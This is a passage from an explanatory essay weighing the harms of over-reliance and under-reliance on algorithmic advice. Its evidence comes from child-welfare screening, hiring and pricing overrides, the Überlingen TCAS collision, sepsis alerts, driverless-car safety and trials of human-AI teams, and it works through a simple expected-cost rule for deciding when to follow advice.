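Teams with the score chose different children to investigate. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6% when it did not. The children whom teams with the score decided not to investigate also came to less harm than those whom teams without it decided not to investigate. Teams with the score mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes in the family more often in their notes. Grimon and Mills suggest that having the score meant the teams didn't have to piece together a long family history, so they could think about what the new allegation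 meant given that history.

Grimon and Mills estimated whether children would have been safer if the county had simply investigated the highest-scoring 30%. They assumed that children the algorithm would have passed over would be no worse off without an investigation, which favoured the algorithm. Even so, for any realistic benefit from an investigation, the algorithm alone did no better than the teams with the score, and the difference was too small to be sure which was better.

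When teams could not see the score, the children with the maximum score of 20 whom they did not investigate suffered far more harm than average, so a rule requiring teams to investigate such children might have prevented a good deal of harm. With access to the score, teams left out maximum-score children who suffered little more harm than average. The teams' own choices had already achieved most of what the rule could have.

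Part of the reason is that a child at high risk may not benefit much from an investigation. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had already been investigated in the previous year, and another visit might add little. The algorithm didn't predict that benefit, but it is a legitimate aim, and in this case the researchers could measure whether pursuing it left children better off.

The tool also narrowed the racial gap in investigations of children with below-average scores. Teams without it were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others, while teams with it investigated both groups at similar rates. The trial included only 170 Black children, so the size of this change is very uncertain. If the algorithm had made the decisions alone, the county would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income families than the social workers did, with no sign that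 this would have made the children safer.

### Managers who override at work

In business, the goal of an override is often clearer, because companies want profit and track it. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that hired low-skilled service workers and introduced a computerised job test. The test graded applicants green, yellow or red by how well they were likely to do. Managers could still hire whom they liked, including a yellow applicant when a green one was available.

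After the firms began using the test, new workers stayed in the job about 15% longer. The managers who went against the test most often ended up with worse workers than other managers did, as Angelova and colleagues note in comparing the study with their own. If these managers had overridden the test only when they knew something useful about an applicant, their workers should have been at least as good. Hoffman and colleagues compared managers who had similar applicants, so a shortage of green candidates doesn't explain the difference.

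We can't observe how rejected applicants would have performed, but some green applicants whom a manager had passed over were hired later. They tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them. Where firms recorded output, Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that the overrides had brought in more productive workers, which might have justified hiring people who left sooner.

The fashion chain Zara used a program to recommend prices for clearance sales. In an earlier field test, Caro and Gallien found that its prices raised clearance revenue by about 6%. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examined when managers set different prices. Managers were more likely to follow the program when it predicted that a product would sell out before the end of the sale. Caro and de Tejada Cuenca think this was because managers could easily see unsold stock piling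 up but not the revenue they lost by cutting prices too far. Zara wanted to clear its stock, but it cared more about revenue. When it drew the managers' attention to revenue, they followed the recommendations more often and revenue rose.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment with a car parts retailer in which merchants could override a program's recommendations. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by nearly 6% on average. The losses came from established products, for which the program had plenty of past sales data. For newer products whose sales were still growing, overrides increased profitability.

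## What has distrust of automated warnings and driverless cars cost?

Judges and managers mostly dealt with fairly common events, such as missed court dates and unsold clothes. Warning systems are built to detect rare events, so even a good system can give mostly false alarms.

### Why an alarm that is usually false can be worth answering

Suppose 1% of 10,000 hospital patients have a dangerous illness. A test has 95% sensitivity, meaning it flags 95% of ill patients, and 95% specificity, meaning it clears 95% of those who are not ill.

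| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| **No alarm** | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |

About 84% of the alarms are false. Staff should still answer them if missing an ill patient is 50 times as bad as checking a healthy one. If each needless check counts as one unit of harm, answering every alarm causes 745 units, with 495 from needless checks and 250 from the five ill patients the test misses. Ignoring every alarm means missing all 100 ill patients, which causes 5,000 units. Ignoring the alarms would be better only if missing an ill patient were less than about five times as bad as a needless check.

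In practice, staff find that only about one alarm in six is real. A nurse who answers five alarms has a 42% chance of finding that all five were false, and about one nurse in six will find nothing in the first ten. Ignoring an alarm also seems to work, because five times out of six nothing bad follows. But a nurse who answers only one alarm in six at random, to match that rate, will miss about 79 of the 95 ill patients whom the test found.

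A designer can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence of illness. Suppose a stricter setting catches 80 of the 100 ill patients and wrongly flags only 99 healthy ones, so nearly half its alarms are true. If staff answer every alarm, the stricter setting is worse, because the extra missed cases raise the total harm from 745 to 1,099. But the stricter setting is better if staff answer all of its alarms and would answer fewer than about 92% of the original test's. A designer who assumes that people will answer every alarm will therefore tend to make the system too sensitive.

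The calculation counts every needless check as equally harmful. On a busy ward, each extra check takes staff away from patients who need them, so the harm from each check rises with the number of alarms. The calculation also depends on staff learning something from a true alarm. With the Epic sepsis model in Michigan, they often didn't, because doctors were already treating most of the patients it correctly flagged.

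### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev 154 passenger jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both planes had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that estimates the paths of nearby aircraft from their radio signals. If it predicts a collision, it instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend. It works independently of air traffic controllers, who could not see its instructions.

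German investigators reconstructed the last minute from flight recorders and radio traffic in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

| Time (UTC) | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | No instruction | The controller tells the crew to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS instructs the crew to descend, and they do | TCAS instructs the crew to climb just as they begin to descend |
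| 21:35:03 | Descending | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS instructs the crew to descend faster, and they do | Descending |
| 21:35:19 | The crew report their TCAS descent by radio, but the controller doesn't hear | Descending |
| 21:35:24 | Descending | TCAS instructs the crew to climb faster, but they keep descending |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

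A copilot with no official role on the Tupolev's flight pointed out twice that TCAS was calling for a climb. The first time, the instructor in command replied that the controller was "guiding us down".

The controller told the Tupolev to descend late, but BFU concluded that the descent would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not also instructed the Boeing to descend. The planes would also have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS. They collided because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. Whether a pilot can safely ignore a TCAS instruction therefore depends on what the other crew does, which the pilot has only seconds to guess.

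The BFU could not establish why the instructor followed the controller's instruction. He may have had reservations about TCAS or just great confidence in controllers, and he may not have known that TCAS normally gives the other plane the opposite instruction. The controller had spoken urgently, and the crew had already begun to descend when TCAS called for a climb.

Pilots had conflicting guidance on whether to follow TCAS or air traffic control. One passage in the Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction, while others described air traffic control as the main protection against collisions and left the final decision to the captain. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, also left the choice to pilots' judgement in its procedures, but training guidance it sent to governments in 1997 advised pilots to follow TCAS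 if the two conflicted. FlightGlobal reported that both crews were following their own countries' standard procedures, which seems to conflict with the prohibition in the Tupolev's manual. The Tupolev's crew had taken a course on TCAS but had never practised with it in a simulator, because their simulators didn't have it.

Distrust of TCAS doesn't fully explain this disaster. The Swiss company responsible for that airspace had one controller working at two screens while a colleague rested. Technicians had put the radar system into a reduced mode, without the visual alert that would have warned him roughly two and a half minutes before the collision. They had also disconnected the main telephone lines, so controllers in Karlsruhe, who had seen the danger, couldn't reach him in 11 attempts. BFU named the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev's descent against its TCAS command as the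 two immediate causes, and contradictory rules and thin staffing as underlying ones.

TCAS could reverse its instructions during an encounter, but only under strict conditions, which were not met here. Its designers had limited reversals because pilots would lose confidence in a system that frequently reversed its instructions. The limits protected pilots' trust in most encounters but made TCAS less flexible in this one.

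In October 2002, BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow TCAS whatever a controller told them. ICAO changed its procedures in November 2003 to require this, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Bracing the Last Line of Defense Against Midair Collisions* (2004). According to an ICAO paper, a related amendment on airlines' collision avoidance policies and training took effect on 27 November 2003. National authorities put the rule into their own instructions. Malaysia's aviation authority, CAAM, tells pilots to follow TCAS even if it conflicts with air traffic control, unless doing so would endanger the plane. Warnings that the plane is about to stall or hit the ground take priority over TCAS.

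The new rule removed a choice that pilots had no good basis for making, but pilots did not always obey it. Swiss investigators reported in 2013 on a crew who followed TCAS at first and then switched to the controller's instructions. Their plane and another came within 50 feet of each other vertically and about 0.6 nautical miles horizontally.

### Sepsis alerts answered late

Hospital staff can also lose some of the benefit of a warning by responding slowly. Roy Adams of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues studied this in 2022 at five hospitals that used TREWS, a machine-learning system that alerts staff when a patient shows signs of sepsis. Physician's Weekly reports that the system monitored 590,736 patients. The researchers focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it had flagged before they received antibiotics.

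Clinicians confirmed about 4,200 of these alerts within three hours and nearly 2,700 later, according to TechNewsLit. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician had confirmed the alert within three hours. That is a relative reduction of 18.7%, which implies death rates of roughly 14% with prompt confirmation and 18% with later confirmation. Among patients whom the system also flagged as high-risk, the difference was 4.5 points, as Medical Xpress (2022) reports. Clinicians also ordered the first antibiotics nearly two hours sooner for patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly.

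If the delay caused the whole difference, answering the late alerts promptly would have prevented about 90 deaths in two and a half years. But the study can't establish that the delay was the cause. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that a late response may reflect a small or overwhelmed care team, whose patients might do worse with or without an alert. Unusual symptoms could also bias the comparison, since doctors might take longer to recognise sepsis in those patients and find it harder to treat. If clinicians rushed to the sickest patients, who were the most likely to die, the comparison could instead understate the harm of delay. The researchers could adjust only for differences that appeared in the records.

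The study also doesn't show how much of the delay came from distrust, since a nurse who believes every alert will still answer late if three other patients need attention first. And it doesn't show whether the hospitals did better with TREWS than they would have without it, because the system monitored the patients in both groups. Several of the researchers had financial ties to Bayesian Health, which sells the system.

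A randomised trial could separate these explanations. If nobody confirmed an alert within, say, 30 minutes, the hospital could page a second clinician for a randomly chosen half of the patients. If those patients survived more often, the delay must have been doing harm. Interviews with the staff who had not responded could help show whether they doubted the alert or had no time to look at it.

False alarms probably explain some of the slow responses to systems like this. Albert Wu, a co-author of the study, said in AMA's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* that most earlier systems had been wrong much more often than right, and that this had undermined confidence. The researchers suggested prioritizing alerts about high-risk patients so that staff have fewer to answer, which is like choosing the stricter setting in the earlier example.

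### The cost of waiting for nearly perfect cars

A pilot or nurse who distrusts a warning system still has it, but when a society waits for a better system, nobody benefits from the existing one. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the American research organisation RAND estimated the harm such a delay might cause with driverless cars. They compared allowing the cars into general use once they were 10% safer than the average American driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.

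RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* modeled 500 scenarios, which varied in when the cars arrived, how fast people adopted them and how fast they improved. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* reports that launching early saved more lives than waiting in nearly all conditions over the short term, and in every combination the researchers explored over the long term. The difference could be thousands of lives over 15 years and hundreds of thousands over 30.

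An example with invented improvement rates shows where such large numbers come from:

1. American drivers are involved in crashes that kill about 35,000 people a year, close to the figure of 35,200 in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*. Suppose that driverless cars take over a fifth of all driving, which would otherwise account for 7,000 of those deaths.
2. If the cars start out 10% safer, they prevent 700 deaths a year. With experience on the road, they improve steadily until they are 90% safer after ten years. Over that decade, they prevent about 35,000 deaths.
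3. In the second decade they prevent 6,300 deaths a year, or 63,000 in all.
4. Suppose the country instead keeps the cars in testing until they are 90% safer, and this takes 20 years because they get less experience. Nobody is saved in that time, so waiting has cost 98,000 lives.

If the cars could become 90% safer after ten years of testing alone, waiting would cause only 35,000 extra deaths. Nearly two thirds of the extra deaths in the example therefore come from the assumption that the cars improve faster in general use. AZPM's *Waiting for Perfect Self-Driving Cars Could Cost Lives* (2017) also gives improvement through experience as one reason to launch early.

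If driverless cars are safer than the drivers they replace, each year of use saves lives, and waiting can save more only if an early launch slows later progress. A few shocking crashes might do this by turning people against the cars for many years. Kalra and Groves's results are a strong argument against demanding perfect cars, but they apply only to cars that are safer than the people who would otherwise be driving.

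### Are driverless cars safer now?

The best evidence comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compared their crashes with those of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

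| Type of crash | Difference from human drivers | Fewer crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Someone was injured | −82% | 841 |
| Someone was seriously injured or killed | −95% | 55 |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | −82% | 357 |
| A pedestrian was injured | −93% | 87 |
| A cyclist was injured | −86% | 56 |

This is Waymo's own count, but other researchers can check it because Waymo must report its crashes to the federal road safety regulator and publishes the data behind its comparisons. The methods have also appeared in peer-reviewed papers.

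About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raised the human injury crash rate to account for them. With this correction, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Without it, they would still have had about 74% fewer. The airbag comparison also shows an 82% reduction, and it uses no such correction.

The choice of human drivers matters more, because the comparison includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Including them is right for estimating how the taxis affect safety on today's roads, but a sober, careful driver who turns down a Waymo probably gives up less than an 82% reduction in risk. Someone who takes an ordinary taxi instead may also have a better driver than average, but Waymo found no public data that would allow that comparison. The age of the human-driven cars explains little of the difference. In an insurance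 study that Waymo describes, its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars built between 2018 and 2021.

Waymo's cars have driven too few miles to show much about deaths. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, with about 35,200 deaths, or roughly one for every 90 million miles. Average drivers would cause about three deaths in the distance Waymo has covered, and a fleet no safer than average would still have a 5% chance of causing none. To detect a 10% reduction in deaths, the smallest improvement that would satisfy Kalra and Groves's early-launch policy, a company would need around 30 billion miles, more than 100 times Waymo's total. Cars could cover that distance only if regulators had already allowed them into wide use, so in practice regulators have to judge from injuries, insurance claims and simulations.

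On city streets, Waymo's cars have had far more than 10% fewer injury crashes than average drivers over the same distance. The overall reduction even exceeds RAND's 75% threshold, although it was 71% in Phoenix and 65% in Los Angeles. About three more injury crashes happen for every million miles that average drivers cover in these cities instead of Waymo's cars. Many of the people hurt are pedestrians, cyclists and passengers in other cars, who did not choose the driver.

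These figures apply only to the conditions the cars drove in. The human benchmark excludes freeways and covers cities that get little snow. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars had driven only on urban roads the company had already mapped.

### California's freeway ban

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered Waymo to keep its driverless cars off the state's freeways. Six days earlier, three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near San Francisco, as reported in the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

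The DMV judged that Waymo's cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working, although nobody was hurt and the cars hit nothing. According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), Waymo had already paused freeway trips in several cities in May to improve how its cars handled construction zones, and the November incident happened despite earlier restrictions and corrections. Before the cars can return, Waymo must show that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

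The order covers only California, but Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo also stopped using freeways in its other markets. The company had offered freeway trips in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Its cars kept driving on ordinary streets.

The DMV had evidence of a particular fault that persisted after attempts to fix it, and it restricted the cars only on the roads where that fault was most dangerous. The 82% safety figure is a poor basis for judging this ban because it leaves out freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too little for a statistical comparison. Lee and See would call this distrust with high specificity, because it applied to only one function.

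If Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers on freeways overall, even with their trouble at construction sites, the ban will lead to more crashes. But a car that enters a work zone at freeway speed could kill several people at once, and a few months without a collision would not rule that out. We can't yet tell which risk is greater.

### Who or what is holding driverless cars back?

Waymo's total of 271 million miles is less than 0.01% of the distance Americans drive in a year. Public distrust can explain only some of that gap, because most Americans have not had access to a driverless taxi. Waymo operated in 15 American cities in November 2026, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). As it expands, the company tests its cars on closed courses and in phases on public roads.

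| Obstacle | Example | Would more public trust remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Cars that drive into construction zones | No |
| Regulatory | California's freeway order | Not directly, because the DMV wants evidence that the cars can handle these situations |
| Cost | Buying cars, then mapping and testing in each new city | Only partly, by bringing in more paying passengers |
| Distrust | A passenger who chooses a human driver although a driverless taxi is just as cheap and quick | Yes |

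The obstacles can overlap. Frightened voters may lead politicians to ask for more proof than the risks justify, and an obstacle caused by distrust will then look like one caused by regulation. A real technical fault can also make people reasonably wary, as the construction-zone incidents might.

Researchers could isolate the harm caused by distrust in a city where driverless taxis already operate. They could randomly offer people a driverless or human-driven taxi at the same price and with the same wait, count the refusals of each, and multiply the extra refusals of driverless taxis by the difference in crash rates on those streets. If passengers have to queue for driverless taxis, the number of cars is limiting their use, but if the cars stand idle at a competitive price, distrust is a more likely explanation.

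## Is under-reliance worse than over-reliance?

Either error can be worse. When a person and an algorithm disagree, the better choice depends on how likely the algorithm is to be right and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### A rule for disagreements

Suppose a person and an algorithm disagree on a yes-or-no decision, so exactly one of them is right. Let *p* be the probability that the algorithm is right, *A* the harm from accepting wrong advice, and *R* the harm from rejecting right advice.

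1. Following the algorithm is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *A*.
2. Rejecting the algorithm is a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *p* × *R*.
3. Following is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × *A* is less than *p* × *R*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *A* ÷ (*A* + *R*)

If accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice are equally bad, a person should accept advice that is more than 50% likely to be right. If accepting wrong advice is three times as bad, the threshold rises to 75%. A person should then reject advice that has a 70% chance of being right, even though it is probably right, but rejecting advice that has a 90% chance of being right does more harm than good on average.

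Choosing wrongly adds an expected loss of (*A* + *R*) multiplied by the distance between *p* and the threshold. If *A* is 3 and *R* is 1, the threshold is 75%. Someone who follows advice that is 60% likely to be right has an expected loss of 1.2, compared with 0.6 for rejecting it. Someone who rejects advice that is 90% likely to be right has an expected loss of 0.9, compared with 0.3 for following it. Each mistake adds 0.6 because both probabilities are 15 percentage points from the threshold. Once the threshold reflects the losses from both kinds of error, neither kind calls for extra caution.

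The rule depends on how likely the algorithm is to be right when it and the person disagree, which can be much lower than its overall accuracy. In the earlier example of 100 yes-or-no decisions, the algorithm was right in 85 cases and the person in 70, but the algorithm was right in only 25 of their 35 disagreements, or 71%. If accepting wrong advice is three times as bad as rejecting correct advice, following the algorithm in every disagreement causes 10 × 3 = 30 units of harm, while rejecting it every time causes 25. The person should therefore overrule the algorithm whenever they disagree, even though it is more accurate overall, unless something about the case shows that it is more reliable than usual.

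*A* and *R* can also swap values within the same job. Agarwal and colleagues inferred that radiologists treat a false alarm as about half as bad as a missed condition. If an AI flags something that the radiologist thinks is harmless, accepting a wrong flag causes a false alarm and rejecting a right one causes a miss, so the threshold is 33%. If the AI clears a patient the radiologist is worried about, the costs are reversed and the threshold is 67%. The radiologist should therefore need more confidence in the AI to accept an all-clear than to accept a warning.

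### Returning to the existing standard of care

People who fear over-reliance more are in effect claiming that *A* is usually larger than *R*. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) make this argument for health workers in rural India in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*. A worker who rejects a correct answer "falls back to the existing standard of care", meaning her training, supervisors and peers, so at worst the chatbot has added nothing. But if she accepts an incorrect answer, she may give the wrong dose and leave the patient worse off than without the chatbot.

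The workers in the study were 61 women from India's network of nearly a million community health workers. The researchers showed them mocked-up WhatsApp answers, half of them wrong, and asked whether they would follow each one. On routine questions with a clear answer, such as when to give a vaccine, they said they would follow 84.7% of the right answers and 58.7% of the wrong ones. Accepting wrong advice was plainly the bigger problem in this experiment, but that depends partly on how often the chatbot was wrong. The next table applies the same two rates to chatbots of different accuracy:

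| Right answers per 100 | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted, counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.7 | 29.4 | 88.1 |
| 80 | 12.2 | 11.7 | 35.2 |
| 95 | 14.5 | 2.9 | 8.8 |

With a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, the workers would lose more by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice, even if each accepted error were three times as bad. They would probably learn to follow a better chatbot more often, so the middle columns overstate the rejections. Experiments tend to include many more errors than a good system makes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in which one group of doctors received AI recommendations with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Such experiments can show how people respond to an error, but not how much harm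 over-reliance does in ordinary use.

The fallback argument also depends on the worker doing something reasonable without the chatbot. In one of the harder scenarios, a mother wanted to give birth in a health facility against her family's wishes. The right advice was to keep counselling the family, and the wrong advice was to stop. A worker who rejects the right advice and stops counselling leaves the mother in the same danger as a worker who accepts the wrong advice.

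Wadhwa and colleagues themselves describe a weak fallback. The workers often have limited training, little supervision and delayed access to experts. A missed referral for pre-eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, can threaten a woman's life. One worker said she stopped asking her supervisor about mistakes after he scolded her in front of 15 colleagues. Another often had no phone signal and had to find a colleague on the road or go to the health centre.

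The argument is more convincing as advice to a health ministry deciding whether to introduce a chatbot. The ministry should want to know whether the chatbot will make patients worse off than they are now, which only accepted errors can do. When a worker is deciding about one patient, the chatbot is already there, and a harm she could have prevented counts as much as a harm she causes. Some people disagree because they think causing harm is morally worse than failing to prevent it. They can reflect this by choosing a higher *A*, but they have to say how much higher, and no finite value of *A* justifies rejecting advice that is certain to be right.

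### Shared errors and lost skills

A flaw in a widely used medical program can affect many more patients than a flaw in one doctor's judgment. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that when many organisations buy the same AI system and depend on it too heavily, a shared weakness can cause widespread disruption. They give the example of financial firms whose systems all misinterpret the same news and set off a sudden market crash.

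Relying on a program can do harm even when it makes fewer mistakes than people, because everyone who follows it makes the same mistakes. Suppose doctors each miss a disease in 10% of patients who have it, independently of one another, and a program misses it in 5%. A patient who sees one doctor is better off if the doctor follows the program. But if the patient gets a second opinion, two doctors judging independently have only a 1% chance of both missing the disease. If both follow the program, the chance is still 5%.

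This is a good reason for a health system to keep some independent judgement, but a poor reason for an individual doctor to reject a warning that is probably right. People's errors are not fully independent either. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that emergency doctors as a group gave too much weight to chest pain. Once someone finds a recurring error in a program, its maker may be able to correct it for every hospital at once, while a habit shared by thousands of doctors is much harder to correct.

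Heavy reliance may also cause people to lose skills. Ibrahim and colleagues compare language models with calculators. Losing some speed at mental arithmetic matters little, because calculators are very reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes usually do little harm. Language models are less reliable, and the skills at risk include critical reasoning and judgement, which people need in order to notice when the model is wrong.

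We can add this to the rule as a small cost, *S*, that a person pays each time they follow the algorithm, whether or not it is right:

*p* > (*A* + *S*) ÷ (*A* + *R*)

The threshold rises from 75% to 77.5% when *A* is 3, *R* is 1 and *S* is 0.1. If *S* is larger than *R*, no advice is worth following, however accurate. So the argument from lost skills depends on the size of *S*, which probably varies widely. A doctor who reads a scan carefully before looking at the AI's answer may lose almost nothing by accepting it, while one who stops reading scans may lose the skill altogether.

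### The harm that nobody reports

The main reply to the fallback argument is that people also die under normal practice, such as heart patients whom doctors fail to test and victims of human drivers. Returning to normal practice looks safe only because people are used to these deaths.

Harm from under-reliance is also harder to see. Ibrahim and colleagues mention the lawyers who submitted a court brief with six citations that a language model had invented. Anyone could look up the citations and find that the cases did not exist. If a lawyer ignored a real case that an AI found, and lost, the client would probably never know.

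Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to sort 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database and found that over-reliance had accounted for a sustained share of them over the past decade. But a catalogue of AI failures is better suited to finding over-reliance than under-reliance, because an AI that gives a correct warning has not failed, even if people ignore it. We therefore can't use the count to determine which error does more harm.

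As predictions improve, the expected loss from rejecting them grows proportionally faster than their accuracy. With a threshold of 75%, rejecting advice that is 80% likely to be right has an expected loss of 4 × 0.05 = 0.2. If the advice is 95% likely to be right, the loss is 4 × 0.20 = 0.8, four times as much. This applies only if the algorithm also improves in the cases where people disagree with it. If experts come to override it only when they have good private information, its chance of being right in those cases could stay low while its overall accuracy rises.

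### A trivia tournament with equal stakes

In quiz competitions, the loss from each error is easy to state. For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two tournaments in which 23 experienced players teamed up with AI systems. In one part of each game, the human players agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. A right answer earned ten points, so rejecting a right answer from an AI did as much harm as accepting a wrong one, and the threshold for accepting an AI's answer was 50%.

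The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time. After seeing the AI answers, the players were right 81.7% of the time, which was better than a team could have done by always picking the better of its two AI teammates (77.6%).

Gor and colleagues report that teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt a correct AI answer and were misled 1.7% of the time. The first percentage is 39 of the 998 cases in which the players' first answer was wrong, and the second is 11 of the 666 cases in which it was right. In most of those 666 cases, at least one AI agreed with the players, so there was little to mislead them. The next table separates the cases by whether an AI backed the players' first answer. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

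| | Failed to adopt a right AI answer | Gave up a right answer for a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| One or more AI teammates agreed with the players | 20 of 31 (64.5%) | 3 of 604 (0.5%) |
| No AI teammate agreed with the players | 19 of 967 (2.0%) | 8 of 62 (12.9%) |
| All cases | 39 of 998 (3.9%) | 11 of 666 (1.7%) |

When no AI agreed with them, players were about six times as likely to give up a right answer as to keep a wrong one. They still lost more points through under-reliance, because they had far more chances to gain from the AI than to be misled by it.

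The counts are somewhat uncertain. The two denominators add up to 1,664, but Gor and colleagues report only 1,440 decisions, and their formal definition of being misled would exclude cases in which both AI answers were right. The 12.9% figure is also based on only eight mistakes.

Players who were confident in a wrong first answer failed to switch to the AI's correct one 16.9% of the time, compared with 1.1% for players who were unsure. The confident players made about 30 of the 39 errors of under-reliance. The tournament's error rate was low partly because many players knew they were unsure and had little reason to resist the AI.

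In another part of the game, AI teammates could answer before the humans did, and a team could mute an AI that kept getting things wrong. One team muted its AI immediately after it answered "Willy Wonka", with 90% confidence, to a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat. The correct answer was Christ. With hindsight, teams relied on a bad AI for too long before muting it in 73% of cases. They muted a useful AI too early in only 18%, but that error was larger, at almost half a round.

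### Doctors who followed a useless label

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave 223 physicians an AI that was always wrong. Each saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. The AI had labelled half as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity, but the labels meant nothing. The physicians chose whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

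| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Drug's correct effectiveness rating (0 to 100) | 50 | 0 |
| Physicians' rating for "high sensitivity" patients | 70 | 68 |
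| Physicians' rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51 | 47 |

In the first experiment, the average physician treated about ten fewer patients in the "low sensitivity" group than in the other group. The drug raised each patient's chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so following the label led to about five fewer recoveries per physician.

The physicians had some excuse for not noticing that the label was wrong. They had no reason to suspect it, and the average physician treated only about 17 patients with one label and 27 with the other. With groups that small, nearly three in ten physicians would see recovery rates differ by at least 15 points by chance alone. Their high ratings in the second experiment, where untreated patients recovered just as often as treated ones, are harder to excuse. But that mistake is partly about medicine rather than AI, since people often credit a treatment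 for recoveries that would have happened anyway. The physicians may also have misunderstood the scale, as their ratings for "high sensitivity" patients were close to the share of treated patients who recovered.

Because the label was never right, the physicians had no opportunity to under-rely on it, so the experiments can't show which error doctors make more often. They do show that medical training doesn't protect people from over-reliance, which is a reason to doubt that doctors mainly ignore AI. In the experiment with chest X-rays, professional radiologists gave a good AI too little weight. If doctors can't tell good advice from bad, they may well give too little weight to good advice and too much to bad advice.

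### Do people and AI do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When the people were more accurate than the AI, the combination tended to improve on both. When the AI was more accurate, the combination tended to do worse than the AI. This would be expected if people often override an AI that is better than they are, although accepting its errors can also contribute. The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, so most used AI much weaker than today's.

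Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested a newer model, GPT-5-mini, on questions about facts, long documents, specialist knowledge and deception. On the 952 questions in the main test, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the majority answer of a few online participants was right 49.9% of the time. The people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. These figures imply that the AI was right and the people wrong on about 28%, so when only one side was right, it was the AI about 76% of the time. Always following this AI would clearly be the better policy if accepting a wrong answer were as bad as rejecting a right one, but it would be barely worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer were three times as bad.

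The researchers then showed new participants the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, for the questions on which it was least confident. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

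Xu and colleagues describe this pattern as over-reliance. But if people had relied too much on the AI's wrong answers, we would expect their accuracy on those questions to fall, and it rose slightly. The result shows that the AI's answers helped more when they were right, as expected. The researchers do give examples of participants who used a wrong suggestion as a shortcut, so some over-reliance probably occurred and gains on other questions hid it.

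The researchers also tried combining the two sides automatically, using the human answer only when the AI seemed unsure. The best version was right 69.3% of the time, 0.4 points better than the AI alone, but the study was too small to show whether this was a real improvement. The participants were not experts, and experts might have caught more of the AI's errors. People did best relative to the AI in one of the deception tests, where they were right 83.3% of the time and the AI 81.7%. The AI was better at spotting technical threats, but people were good at noticing social manipulation, and an overseer who always deferred to the AI would lose that advantage.

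### Does the law worry about only one error?

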